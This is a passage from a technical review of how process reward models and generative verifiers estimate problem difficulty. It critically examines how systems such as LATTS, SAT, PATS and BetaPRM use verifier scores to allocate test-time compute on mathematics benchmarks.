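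Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four groups by difficulty. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Both patterns held across the model families and all three subject areas.

These verifiers probably reject more correct solutions on hard problems because they tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's, and their own answer is more often wrong when the problem is hard. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in GPT-4o's written checks. On hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem in 39.1% of the checks that rejected a correct solution, which leaves most of the false rejections unexplained.

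A verifier that judges solutions by comparing them with its own answer can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones. It rejects every correct solution and accepts any wrong solution that matches its answer, which is half of them if the wrong choices are random. It therefore classifies none of the correct solutions and half of the wrong ones properly, for an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems, and they give this explanation.

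The finding that difficulty doesn't affect how well verifiers catch wrong solutions has exceptions. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict caught more wrong solutions on easier problems. On GPQA, the rate at which Iyengar's judges accepted wrong answers also varied with difficulty.

The solver's strength affected false acceptance much more clearly. As a verifier in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong. This fits the AIME results above, where the stronger solvers' failed solutions generally got higher scores. When a verifier accepts 83% of a solver's wrong solutions, its acceptance rate also can't vary much with difficulty.

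### Two biases in opposite directions

In the studies above, the Qwen and Math-Shepherd PRMs overestimate success rates, which makes problems look easier than they are. The generative verifiers reject more correct answers on harder problems, which makes those problems look even harder. Zhang and colleagues' experimental PRM, trained on soft continuation labels, also did this, rejecting error-free solutions far more often on olympiad-level problems than on grade-school ones.

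The size of the second bias depends on how often the solver is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers regardless of difficulty, and the solver gets a problem right 30% of the time. If the verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers, the acceptance rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425. If it accepts only 70% of them because the problem is hard, the rate falls to 0.35. Difficulty, measured as one minus the acceptance rate, rises from 0.575 to 0.65 even though the solver's chance of success hasn't changed.

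For a problem that the solver gets right only 2% of the time, the same drop in the verifier's accuracy would raise measured difficulty by only 0.005, because there are few correct answers to reject. The second bias therefore matters most for problems of intermediate difficulty, where extra attempts also often help most. On the hardest problems, nearly all the answers that pass are wrong, and these false acceptances make the problems look easier than they are, whichever type of verifier is used.

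The biases don't reliably cancel out. If a designer switches from a PRM's average score to a generative verifier's acceptance rate, a problem that looked easier than it is may now look harder than it is, and the budget rule would have to change as well.

### Separating right from wrong on hard problems

If the two biases only shifted scores up or down by a predictable amount, a designer could measure the shift on problems with known answers and correct for it. This works only if correct solutions already tend to score higher than wrong ones. A common measure of this tendency is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that guesses.

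Bae calculated the AUROC of stored reward-model scores for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, using only problems that Llama got right less than 20% of the time. On GPQA, all nine reward models he screened had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. On MATH-500, the Qwen PRM reached 0.76 and the next best model 0.60. The Qwen PRM may have failed on GPQA as much because of the subject as the difficulty, since it was built for mathematics and GPQA tests science.

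Bae also turned several of these models into verifiers that accept or reject answers. He set each threshold so that the verifier would accept about 1% or 5% of wrong answers, then measured how many correct answers it accepted. The problems all had pass rates below 30%. The last column below is calculated from his results and the average pass rates, which were 13% for MATH-500 and 12% for GPQA.

| Problems | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
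|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MATH-500 | Qwen PRM | 1% | 15% | 69% |
| Hard MATH-500 | Qwen PRM | 5% | 54% | 62% |
| Hard MATH-500 | InternLM2 Reward 7B | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Hard GPQA | ArmorRM | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Hard GPQA | Qwen PRM | 5% | 3% | 8% |

The first row shows that the same PRM can have both biases. Its average scores are too high, which makes hard problems look easier than they are. But to reject 99% of the wrong answers, Bae had to set the threshold so high that it also rejected 85% of the correct ones. At that threshold, nearly every problem in the group would look almost impossible. The bias depends on whether the system uses the score itself or a strict cutoff.

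The results in the GPQA rows are worse. ArmorRM accepted about 5% of answers, whether correct or wrong, so its acceptance rate would not depend on whether the solver could do the problem. The Qwen PRM accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. If those rates held across problems, its acceptance rate would be slightly lower on problems the solver got right more often, and using one minus that rate as a measure of difficulty would rank easier problems as harder.

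Rescaling the scores can't make them better at separating correct from incorrect solutions, because any correction that keeps solutions in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. If a score is unrelated to whether an answer is right, calibration can only give every solution the average success rate, which doesn't help decide which hard problems should get more attempts.

A stronger verifier may not help much on hard problems either. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were consistently better verifiers. Difficulty here is relative to the 15 models in the study, so with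 more capable verifiers, this relationship would presumably hold up to harder problems before levelling off.

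## Experiments in which raw step scores steer the computation

Several systems use uncalibrated verifier scores directly to control computation, and their papers report large gains. LATTS uses a step's score to decide whether the solver writes another candidate. Chang and colleagues use it to decide whether the solver revises the step, and SAT uses it to decide how fully the solver reasons next. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to guide a search and choose among its results.

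In most of these systems, the score affects both how much computation a step gets and which steps stay in the solution. A verifier that recognizes good steps can raise accuracy just by keeping them, even if its scores are useless for allocating computation. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure difficulty.

### Trying again until a step passes

Uscidda and colleagues show a run of LATTS, with an acceptance threshold of 0.5, on a MATH-500 problem that asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The first five steps pass on the first try, with scores between 0.96 and 1. In the sixth, the solver has to add 6/3, 5/3 and 1. Its first two candidates give 12/3, and the PRM scores them 0.11 and 0.06. The third gives the correct sum, 14/3, and passes with a score of 0.95.

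The solver made its extra attempts where it needed them. The PRM also kept two wrong sums out of the solution, but a much simpler method would have done the same. If the solver had written three candidates for each of the seven steps and kept the best, it would have reached the same answer with 21 candidates instead of nine. The example also shows the risk of using one step's score to judge the next step. The fifth step scored 0.96, yet the solver went wrong on the sixth.

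The version of LATTS that accepts each candidate with a probability equal to its score has the same double effect. Suppose half of a solver's candidates are correct, and the verifier gives correct ones 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. Then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of accepted steps are correct, up from 50% without the verifier.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as solvers and the Qwen PRM as the verifier. On MATH-500, LATTS with the smaller solver matched beam search's best accuracy while generating about one-fiftieth as many tokens. With 32 solutions per problem and a vote weighted by the score of each solution's last step, it matched the accuracy of a single attempt by Llama 3.1 405B.

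These token counts leave out the verifier, which has seven times as many parameters as the smaller solver. In Park and colleagues' tests, a Qwen solver of the verifier's size answered 80% of MATH-500 correctly at the first attempt, so some of LATTS's accuracy probably comes from what the verifier knows about mathematics. The omission matters even more in a second experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the verifier. LATTS did slightly worse with this verifier but still beat the other methods. Uscidda and colleagues do report verifier calls on MATH-500. LATTS with a threshold of 0.99 made about 20 per problem, compared with about 80 for their best beam search at a similar number of tokens, so the saving in calls was about fourfold, far less than 50-fold.

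With the larger solver, the 0.99 threshold beat every baseline at every budget on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and matched Llama 3.1 405B at the high end. On MATH-500, that threshold was best only when the system wrote few solutions. With many solutions to vote among, a threshold of 0.5 and the random rule both did better. Uscidda and colleagues explain that looser rules produce more varied solutions, which helps the vote, but let through small errors that do more damage on hard problems. On this account, the threshold matters because it controls which steps enter the solution, not because it measures difficulty better.

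With a threshold of 0.99 and one solution per MATH-500 problem, going back a step after 32 rejections was more accurate and used less computation than starting over. Two other fallbacks, stopping and continuing with the best rejected candidate, used less computation but were less accurate. The success of backtracking is consistent with a long run of low scores often being the result of a bad earlier step, although a fresh prefix could also help for other reasons.

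The experiments do not compare local difficulty with an independent measure. Uscidda and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials is 1/(1 − Δ), but this follows from defining difficulty by the verifier's acceptance rate. If a faulty verifier rejected most steps containing a fraction, those steps would have a high local difficulty and LATTS would use more trials on them, as the formula predicts. An independent check would compare local difficulty with the share of candidate steps that are correct, or with the solver's success rate before and after each step.

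### Savings when every step is equally hard

LATTS would save computation even if every step were equally difficult. Suppose each candidate for a step has a 50% chance of being correct and a perfect verifier checks each one. A method with a fixed budget needs five candidates per step for a 97% chance that at least one is correct. A solver that stops at the first correct candidate, with a limit of five, has the same chance but writes only 1.9 candidates per step on average, which saves 61% of the computation.

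The saving in computation comes from drawing a correct candidate early by chance. Further attempts at that step have no value, and a verifier can detect that the candidate is correct without estimating how hard the step was. Some of LATTS's advantage over beam search must come from this kind of early stopping.

Uscidda and colleagues also compared LATTS with a method that generates the same number of candidates for every step and continues from the highest-scoring one. LATTS was more accurate for the same number of tokens, but early stopping could explain that result just as well as adaptation to difficulty. They describe a version of LATTS that generates candidates in batches, which becomes this fixed-budget method when the batch size is 32. They varied the batch size, which would show how much accuracy depends on stopping early, but they report only the number of tokens and rounds of generation.

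### Revising steps and choosing among solutions

Chang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of selection in a test where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised its MATH-500 solutions over several rounds, criticizing a step and then rewriting it. When the new step always replaced the old one, accuracy fell below that of the unrevised solutions. When it replaced the old one only if the PRM scored it higher, accuracy rose until the fifth round and then levelled off. The two procedures differed in whether they could keep the old step, so selection made revision raise accuracy instead of lowering it, without any estimate of difficulty.

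One of their examples asks for the binary number 10101001110 in base eight. The solver grouped the digits wrongly and got 5236. Revising the whole solution for five rounds did not fix the error, but revising the faulty step fixed it in one round, and the PRM's score for that step rose from 0.06 to 0.87.

Two further rules use the score to limit computation. The solver revises a step only if it scores below 0.9, and stops if two consecutive rounds add less than 0.2 to the score. A step that starts at 0.75 therefore gets at most two rounds, because by then it has either reached 0.9 or gained too little to continue. A step that stays near 0.1 also gets two. Only steps that start low and keep improving can get the full five rounds.

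Chang and colleagues motivate these rules by the correlation between PRM scores and human difficulty levels, but the second rule depends on how fast the score is rising, so it is closer to an estimate of marginal value than of difficulty. However, the rule also counts a revision as progress when it raises the score without improving the solution.

The full system writes several candidates for each step, revises the chosen one, and repeats the search along several paths. Its largest reported gain, 28.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, is the difference between the accuracy of one ordinary attempt (47.2%) and the system's coverage over 16 paths (75.8%). When the PRM chose the final answer, accuracy was 73.0%, still a large improvement. Without the revisions it was 70.6%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the search.

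Revision also uses tokens, so the table compares runs with and without it at roughly similar token counts. It reports the accuracy of the answer that the PRM chose.

| Benchmark and solver | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-3B | 4 paths with revision | 25,006 | 34.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-3B | 8 paths without revision | 29,424 | 35.9% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-14B | 4 paths with revision | 54,190 | 26.7% |
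| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-14B | 8 paths without revision | 48,700 | 23.3% |

Revision does slightly worse on GPQA and solves one more of the 30 AIME problems. Chang and colleagues ran each setting once and found that repeated runs could differ considerably, so neither difference means much. These results don't clearly show that the revision rules use tokens better than extra search paths would.

The quality of the verifier mattered far more. With Qwen2.5-7B as the solver and 16 paths on MATH-500, accuracy was 86.2% with the Qwen PRM and 76.0% with Math-Shepherd's PRM, compared with 75.2% for one ordinary attempt. But a better PRM improves the choice of candidates and revisions and the final answer, as well as the decision about when to revise, so the ten-point difference can't be credited to better estimates of difficulty.

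Bilal and colleagues' system gives every problem a budget of ten rounds, regardless of the PRM's scores. At the start of each round, prompts make the solver write a plan, pick reasoning tools such as a numerical check, and choose a search method and its size. These choices depend on the problem's text, since the PRM hasn't scored anything yet. The PRM then guides the choice of candidates within the round, and the system returns the solution with the highest average step score from all ten rounds.

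| Method | Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct solution | 43.8% | 71.2% |
| Best of ten direct solutions by PRM score | 44.6% | 72.0% |
| Solver-chosen tools and search, one round | 47.2% | 74.2% |
| Solver-chosen tools and search, ten rounds with PRM selection | 65.4% | 81.4% |

The last row is weaker support for adaptive computation than it appears, because a fixed method also reached 81.4% accuracy. In that method, Qwen reasoned step by step, wrote one solution in each of five rounds and returned the one with the best PRM score. This result is hard to reconcile with the 72.0% for the best of ten direct solutions, so that baseline may be unusually weak.

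The efficiency claim also depends on which fixed method is used for comparison. Bilal and colleagues compare their system with a fixed setup that reaches 81.4% using 131 trillion arithmetic operations per problem. The five-solution setup needs 5.9 trillion, about 22 times fewer. Their evidence therefore supports sampling several solutions and selecting well among them, but doesn't show that choosing a different method for each problem helps on MATH-500.

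The results were weaker on the hardest problems. On MATH-500, the gains were smaller at human level 5 than at levels 1 to 4. On AIME 2024, the full system solved two more of the 30 problems than a single direct solution did, with either solver. On AMO-Bench, a set of 50 olympiad-level problems, it solved one more, and the gain was the same without the extra rounds and PRM selection. Bilal and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the PRM, which can prefer solutions whose steps look correct but whose answer is wrong. That fits the calibration studies, in which failed AIME solutions often got high scores.

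### A score that only changes how the solver reasons

SAT generates a single solution and never discards a step, so its results can't come from selecting better candidates. Its scorer has about 30 million parameters, most of them in an existing text encoder. Huang and colleagues trained only a small network on top of the encoder, in less than five minutes on one GPU.

The solver starts in normal mode. SAT switches it to fast mode after six steps in a row with a difficulty (one minus the score) below 0.2, and to slow mode after five in a row above 0.6. A run of 35 steps above 0.85 in slow mode triggers skip mode, which instructs the solver to summarize, make a reasonable guess and finish. SAT signals each mode with a short tag in the solver's text, and the initial prompt explains the tags. For the solver to leave fast or slow mode, the difficulty has to cross the threshold by a margin of 0.1,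 which keeps the solver from switching rapidly back and forth.

Huang and colleagues report that SAT reduced tokens by 25.1% on average and raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with the same solvers' usual reasoning. The table gives the changes by benchmark for the nine solvers. Its figures are simple averages of the changes in the published results, so the token savings don't exactly match the 25.1% average.

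| Benchmark | Problems | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −47% | −0.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | −32% | +0.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | −25% | +3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | −19% | +1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | −15% | +3.0 |

The token savings are consistent, but nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from three small benchmarks. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, while Qwen3-32B rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each change is a difference of three problems, so neither is strong evidence.

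Some of the gain also came from more solutions finishing within the token limit. Solvers could write at most 16,384 tokens, and a solution that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong. Across the five benchmarks, SAT reduced such failures for the four Qwen3 models by 38, from 154 to 116. The net gain for these models was about 33 correct answers, so finishing in time could account for most or all of it. Any method that shortened the reasoning without damaging it would have a similar benefit.

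The share of steps in each mode is better evidence that the scores contain information about difficulty. With Qwen3-14B, 98.9% of steps on GSM8K were in fast mode, compared with 50.3% on AIME 2025, where another 26.8% were in slow or skip mode. The weaker Qwen3-4B spent 39.5% of its AIME steps in those two modes. The scores thus change in the expected direction with both the benchmark and the solver. But these averages over whole benchmarks would look the same if SAT could detect hard problems but not which of their steps were hard.

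Huang and colleagues removed one mode at a time in tests on MATH-500 with Qwen3-14B, and the results raise more doubt about individual steps.

| Version | Change in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 0 | 96.2% |
| SAT | −36.9% | 96.6% |
| SAT without fast mode | −29.9% | 97.0% |
| SAT without slow mode | −40.5% | 95.8% |

Without fast mode, SAT no longer prompted the solver to be brief on easy steps, yet it kept about four-fifths of the savings. Most of the savings in this test must therefore come from something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that the solver spent less time in loops of making, repairing and rechecking errors. The initial prompt, which describes all the modes, may also have changed how the solver reasoned. The accuracies differ by at most six problems out of 500, so they are weak evidence for the claim that slow mode is essential.

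Moving the fast threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 and the slow threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 changed the average number of tokens by only about 2%. Replacing the small scorer with one of about 7 billion parameters left accuracy almost the same. This robustness is convenient for users, but it would also be expected if the exact labeling of steps didn't matter much. The results don't settle whether the labeling matters, because scores that cluster near 0 and 1 would produce the same insensitivity to thresholds.

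SAT was least effective at stopping attempts that were going to fail. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, it saved 24.3% of tokens on the problems the solver got right and 5.2% on those it got wrong. Ten of the 12 failures ran to the token limit, although skip mode exists to end hopeless attempts early. Those ten could have been stopped sooner without losing a correct answer. Huang and colleagues argue that hard problems need long exploration and leave little to prune, which may be true of attempts that could still succeed.

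### Random budgets as a control

An experiment that separates selection from allocation would have to keep the selection rule but break the link between scores and budgets. One way is to record the budget each step received, shuffle these budgets among the steps, and run the system again. The mix of budgets stays the same, and the verifier still picks the best candidate. If accuracy falls, allocating by score was putting computation where it was more useful, but if accuracy stays the same, the gain came from selection or some other part of the system.

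For SAT, the equivalent control is to assign the modes at random in their original proportions. LATTS needs a different design because its budget depends on when a candidate passes. The solver could generate a few candidates to estimate local difficulty, discard them, and then generate a new set whose size is based on either the real estimate or a shuffled one. The verifier would choose from the new set in the same way in both cases. None of the four papers includes such a control.

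*PATS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates two, four or eight candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest PRM score. That score also sets the number of candidates for the next step. A score of at least 0.85 lowers the number by one level, and a score below 0.75 raises it to eight. If the best candidate scores below 0.4, the solver redoes the step once with eight new candidates. One baseline still uses the verifier to choose each step, but after the first step it picks the number of candidates at random from two, four and eight. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver and the Qwen PRM as the verifier.

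| Candidates per step | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 55.5% | 1,354 |
| Always 4 | 58.4% | 2,618 |
| Always 8 | 61.6% | 5,071 |
| 2, 4 or 8 at random | 56.4% | 3,648 |
| 2, 4 or 8 by score | 61.3% | 2,808 |

Setting the number by score was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than setting it at random, and used 23% fewer tokens. This is the best evidence among these experiments that raw step scores help decide where to compute, but it is weakened by the fact that about 90% of the difference comes from eight problems, five of the 40 in AMC 2023 and three of the 30 in AIME 2024. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, the two methods had the same accuracy.

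The random baseline also seems to lack the rule for redoing steps that score below 0.4. This rule replaces bad steps, so it improves selection as well as adding computation. A fair comparison would give the random baseline the same rule.

Random budgets also have a mathematical disadvantage. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of being correct. With four candidates, the chance that none is correct is 6.25%. If the solver writes two, four or eight with equal probability, that chance averages 10.5%, even though the solver writes 4.7 candidates on average. Adding candidates at some steps lowers the chance of failure by less than removing them at others raises it. This may be why the random version did worse than always writing four candidates, despite using more tokens.

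The adaptive method therefore also needs to be compared with a fixed budget of similar size. Setting the number of candidates by score gained 2.9 points on average over using four candidates for every step, with 7% more tokens. On MATH-500 alone, the two were nearly equal, with the adaptive method reaching 80.6% with 2,068 tokens and the fixed budget 80.2% with 2,204. Score-based budgets may help on competition problems, but the 70 tested are too few to be sure.

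*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) provides another partial comparison. Its system ranks candidate steps with a lightweight score and sends only the top few to a PRM. The number sent depends on how widely the lightweight scores are spread, so it reflects uncertainty about the choice, not the level of any PRM score. With Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, the full system reached 55.2% accuracy with 44.8 verifier calls per problem, compared with 51.8% and 54 calls for a version that sent a fixed number. But the full system also ranks candidates with a learned model that the fixed version lacks, so better ranking could explain some or all of the improvement.

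Experiments can separate the two effects when the signal used to set the budget isn't also used to choose the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, which sets budgets from the solver's own uncertainty, attributes at least half of its gain over equal budgets to allocation alone. Bae tested the value of information more directly by adding noise to estimates of each problem's pass rate while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The gain shrank as the noise grew. The same test would work for PRM scores if a noisy copy of the scores were used to set the budgets and the original scores were used to choose the steps.

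## Experiments in which corrected scores set the budget

In a best-of-N experiment, Park and colleagues gave the same budget rule either a PRM's raw scores or corrected ones. The original PRM chose the final answer in both cases, so the correction could affect only the number of samples.

### A deliberately cautious estimate

Park and colleagues corrected the scores by fine-tuning the PRM to predict success rates. They measured these rates for each of their six solvers on 500 problems from the MATH training set, again with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per prefix. The fine-tuning changed only a small part of the PRM, which could still produce its original scores in the same pass.

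A PRM trained in the usual way tends to predict the average success rate of similar-looking prefixes, which is a poor basis for a budget. Suppose that 80% of a group of similar-looking problems have a success probability of 0.6 and the other 20% have 0.05. The average is 0.49, so the formula assigns four samples for a 90% target. On the harder problems, four samples include a correct one only 19% of the time.

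Park and colleagues therefore used quantile regression, which predicts a chosen point in the distribution of success rates instead of the average. They set budgets with the 10% quantile, the value that about a tenth of the rates fall below. In the example it is 0.05, which leads to a budget of 45 samples and gives the harder problems their 90% chance. The easier problems also get 45 samples, although they need only three.

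The training loss produces the caution by penalizing errors unequally. If r is the estimate and p is the measured success rate, the loss for the 10% quantile is

0.1 × (p − r) when p is above r, and 0.9 × (r − p) when p is below r.

The loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size, so training lowers r until only about a tenth of the measured rates lie below it.

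Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that the samples include a correct solution. With a 99% target, the bound is at most 0.99 × 0.9 = 89%, because the cautious estimate will still be too high for about one problem in ten. The proof assumes that the number of samples is not capped and that new problems resemble the training problems, which AIME problems do not.

The correction greatly reduced the Qwen PRM's calibration error. On MATH-500, the ECE of the median predictions ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 across solvers. On AIME, where the raw scores had errors of up to 0.51, the corrected ECE was below 0.10 for all six solvers. However, when every bin had equal weight, the AIME error was still between 0.13 and 0.40, so the few high scores remained unreliable.

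Three simpler corrections, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, worked less well, especially on AIME. They adjust each score by a fixed rule without using the text, whereas quantile regression can use the question itself. The simpler corrections would be of little use for setting N here, because a fixed rule would turn the PRM's nearly identical first scores into nearly identical budgets.

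### One sample or twenty

The table shows the results on MATH-500 with the Qwen PRM, a target of 99% and a cap of 64 samples.

| Solver | Accuracy, raw scores | Accuracy, corrected scores | Average samples, corrected scores | Accuracy, always 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8% | 46.2% | 40.8 | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23.2 | 64.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 75.4% | 15.8 | 76.6% |
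| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15.0 | 85.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 80.4% | 22.0 | 82.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20.1 | 86.4% |

With raw scores, the rule drew about one sample per question for every solver, so accuracy matched that of a single attempt. Park told MIT News that trusting current PRMs would cut the budget "too aggressively", and in this test the raw scores cut it by 98%. The PRM's developer, Qwen, tells users to put a marker after each step and read the score there, so scoring a question without any steps is outside the PRM's normal use.

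With corrected scores, the rule used 23% to 64% of the full budget and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. It gave the weakest solver the most samples and drew about four times as many for problems at human difficulty level 5 as for those at level 1. The corrected scores therefore carry information about both the solver and the problem.

However, the large gap between the raw and corrected results mostly reflects the size of the budget. One arm drew a single sample and the other drew 15 to 41. Drawing 20 samples for every problem, regardless of the PRM's scores, would also have done much better than drawing one. Isolating the value of the scores would require a comparison with a fixed budget of the same average size, which the published results tables don't include. Park and colleagues do plot the accuracy of several fixed budgets at each human level. They argue that their method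 is better because nobody has to choose N in advance, since a value that suits easy problems may be far too small for hard ones. That is a real convenience, but it doesn't establish that the samples go where they help most.

Their experiments with Math-Shepherd's PRM come closer to a fair comparison, because its raw scores did not cause a collapse and led to an average of 5.5 samples per question on MATH-500.

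| Solver | Accuracy, raw scores (5.5 samples) | Accuracy, corrected scores | Average samples, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.1% | 36.3% | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 54.5% | 15.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 75.2% | 74.1% | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.4% | 83.5% | 6.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 74.9% | 77.7% | 19.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 15.9 |

With corrected scores, every solver used more samples, but accuracy was slightly lower for the two Qwen solvers. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.3 points from nearly three times as many samples. If the corrected scores had allocated samples much better, accuracy should have risen more.

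The third PRM, ReasonEval, also did better with raw scores than with corrected ones for five of the six solvers on MATH-500, but for a different reason. ReasonEval selects answers so poorly that extra samples can lower accuracy. With Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was 79.9% for one attempt and 75.0% for best-of-64. The raw scores led to about five samples per question, fewer than the corrected scores did, so ReasonEval had fewer chances to pick a wrong answer.

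On AIME, the corrected Qwen scores saved at most 9% of the budget. The weakest solver received all 64 samples for every problem and solved about one of the 60. This allocation follows the "harder gets more" rule, which Bae found works worst under these conditions.

The AIME accuracies are also too noisy to support a conclusion. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% with the fixed budget to 18.0% with the adaptive one, although the adaptive budget kept 96% of the samples. If the smaller sets had been chosen at random from the same 64 solutions, they would have lost the highest-scoring solution for fewer than 4% of problems on average, and accuracy could not have changed by more than that. Most of the nine-point drop must come from something else, probably a different set of samples.

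Noise in the labels may have made the rule more cautious than Park and colleagues intended. Suppose the solver succeeds on a problem 20% of the time, and the PRM has no uncertainty about this rate. All eight continuations behind a label would fail 17% of the time, so the 10% quantile of the measured rates is zero. With a PRM that predicted this quantile perfectly, the rule would draw the maximum of 64 samples, though the true pass rate requires only 21. At a pass rate of 30%, the quantile would be 0.125, and the rule would draw 35 samples instead of 13. The correction treats randomness in the labels as uncertainty about the problem. More continuations per label would reduce this effect.

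### Setting the width of a beam search

Beam search suits the PRM better because the PRM then scores prefixes that contain steps. Park and colleagues started with a search that keeps eight partial solutions and writes eight continuations of each. One adaptive version changes the number of continuations. The other ranks the partial solutions by their cautious estimates and keeps only as many as it needs to reach a target. Suppose the target is 99%. If the best partial solution has an estimate of 0.5, it needs seven continuations and will get eight, so the search keeps only that one. If the best two have estimates of 0.30 and 0.28, the first would need 13 continuations, more than the eight it will get, so the search keeps both and writes 16 in total.

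On MATH-500, the version that changes the number of continuations used 37% to 99% of the fixed search's generations. Its accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the fixed search's for the four solvers not trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but was 15.2 points higher for R1-Llama-8B. That is a suspiciously large gain from less search, and the fixed search seems to have performed poorly with this solver, reaching 70.2% compared with 82.4% for best-of-64. A narrower search may have given the PRM fewer chances to favor bad solutions, which would fit Snell and colleagues' finding that larger beam searches can lower accuracy on easy problems. But Park and colleagues ran each search only once, and they branched only every five steps to save time.

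The largest saving, 74%, came from Llama-3.1-8B on AIME and is the basis for the paper's claim that the method reduces the budget by up to about 75%. The adaptive search solved four of the 60 problems, and the fixed search solved two. This solver gets AIME problems right 2.7% of the time, so a cautious estimate of its chance of success should nearly always be close to zero and lead to almost the full budget. The estimates during the search were therefore probably too high. The search makes overestimates more likely because it keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, including those that score highly only by mistake.

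None of the beam searches used raw scores to set the width, so these experiments can't show how much the correction contributed.

### A score with its own reliability estimate

The problem of noisy labels has a more direct solution than a cautious quantile. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM called BetaPRM to predict two numbers for each prefix, a success probability μ and a concentration κ that indicates how sure the PRM is of μ. Together they define a beta distribution, a bell-like or flatter curve over the possible success probabilities between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

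σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.5, the PRM predicts that the solver succeeds about half the time. This prediction is very uncertain when κ is 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and fairly certain when κ is 99, which gives 0.05.

The labels are counts, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations, and training rewards predictions that make the observed count likely. If BetaPRM predicts a success probability of 0.5 with no uncertainty, a count of eight has a probability of 19.6% and a count of 12 has 2.8%. If it predicts that every success probability is equally likely, each count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 5.9%. Training therefore rewards confidence when the prediction is right and penalizes it when the prediction is wrong. The calculation already accounts for chance variation in 16 continuations, so BetaPRM's uncertainty about the prefix doesn't have to include it. An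 extra term in the loss discourages high confidence when μ is far from the observed rate.

Li and colleagues use both numbers to allocate up to 16 candidate solutions:

1. The solver writes a small batch of solutions, and BetaPRM gives each an average step score with a penalty for uncertainty.
2. The system stops if a pessimistic score for the best solution is higher than an optimistic score for every other one.
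3. Otherwise, it takes the rival with the highest optimistic score and finds the first step that looks bad, or the most uncertain step if none does.
4. The solver rewrites the rival from that point, and the test repeats.

The stopping test measures how settled the choice between solutions is rather than how hard the problem is. An easy problem with four equally good solutions can fail the test because none is clearly ahead.

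The experiments used four benchmarks of mathematical problems with images. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that reads images and text, wrote the solutions. The adaptive method used 16.8% to 33.6% fewer tokens than BetaPRM choosing from a fixed 16 solutions, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. Without the stopping test, accuracy was no better than with the fixed 16 on any benchmark and was usually a little lower. The accuracy gain came from stopping, perhaps because each extra solution is another chance for the PRM to choose wrongly. A fixed best-of-8 might have had some of the same benefit, but Li and colleagues did not test a fixed budget smaller than 16.

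They also ran their allocation method with a standard PRM, trained on the same data to predict a single score. One version used only that score. Another replaced the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)). The table gives average accuracy and total tokens over the four benchmarks, for PRMs built on two different models. Best-of-16 is assumed to use the same number of tokens with either kind of PRM, since the same solver generates 16 solutions in both cases.

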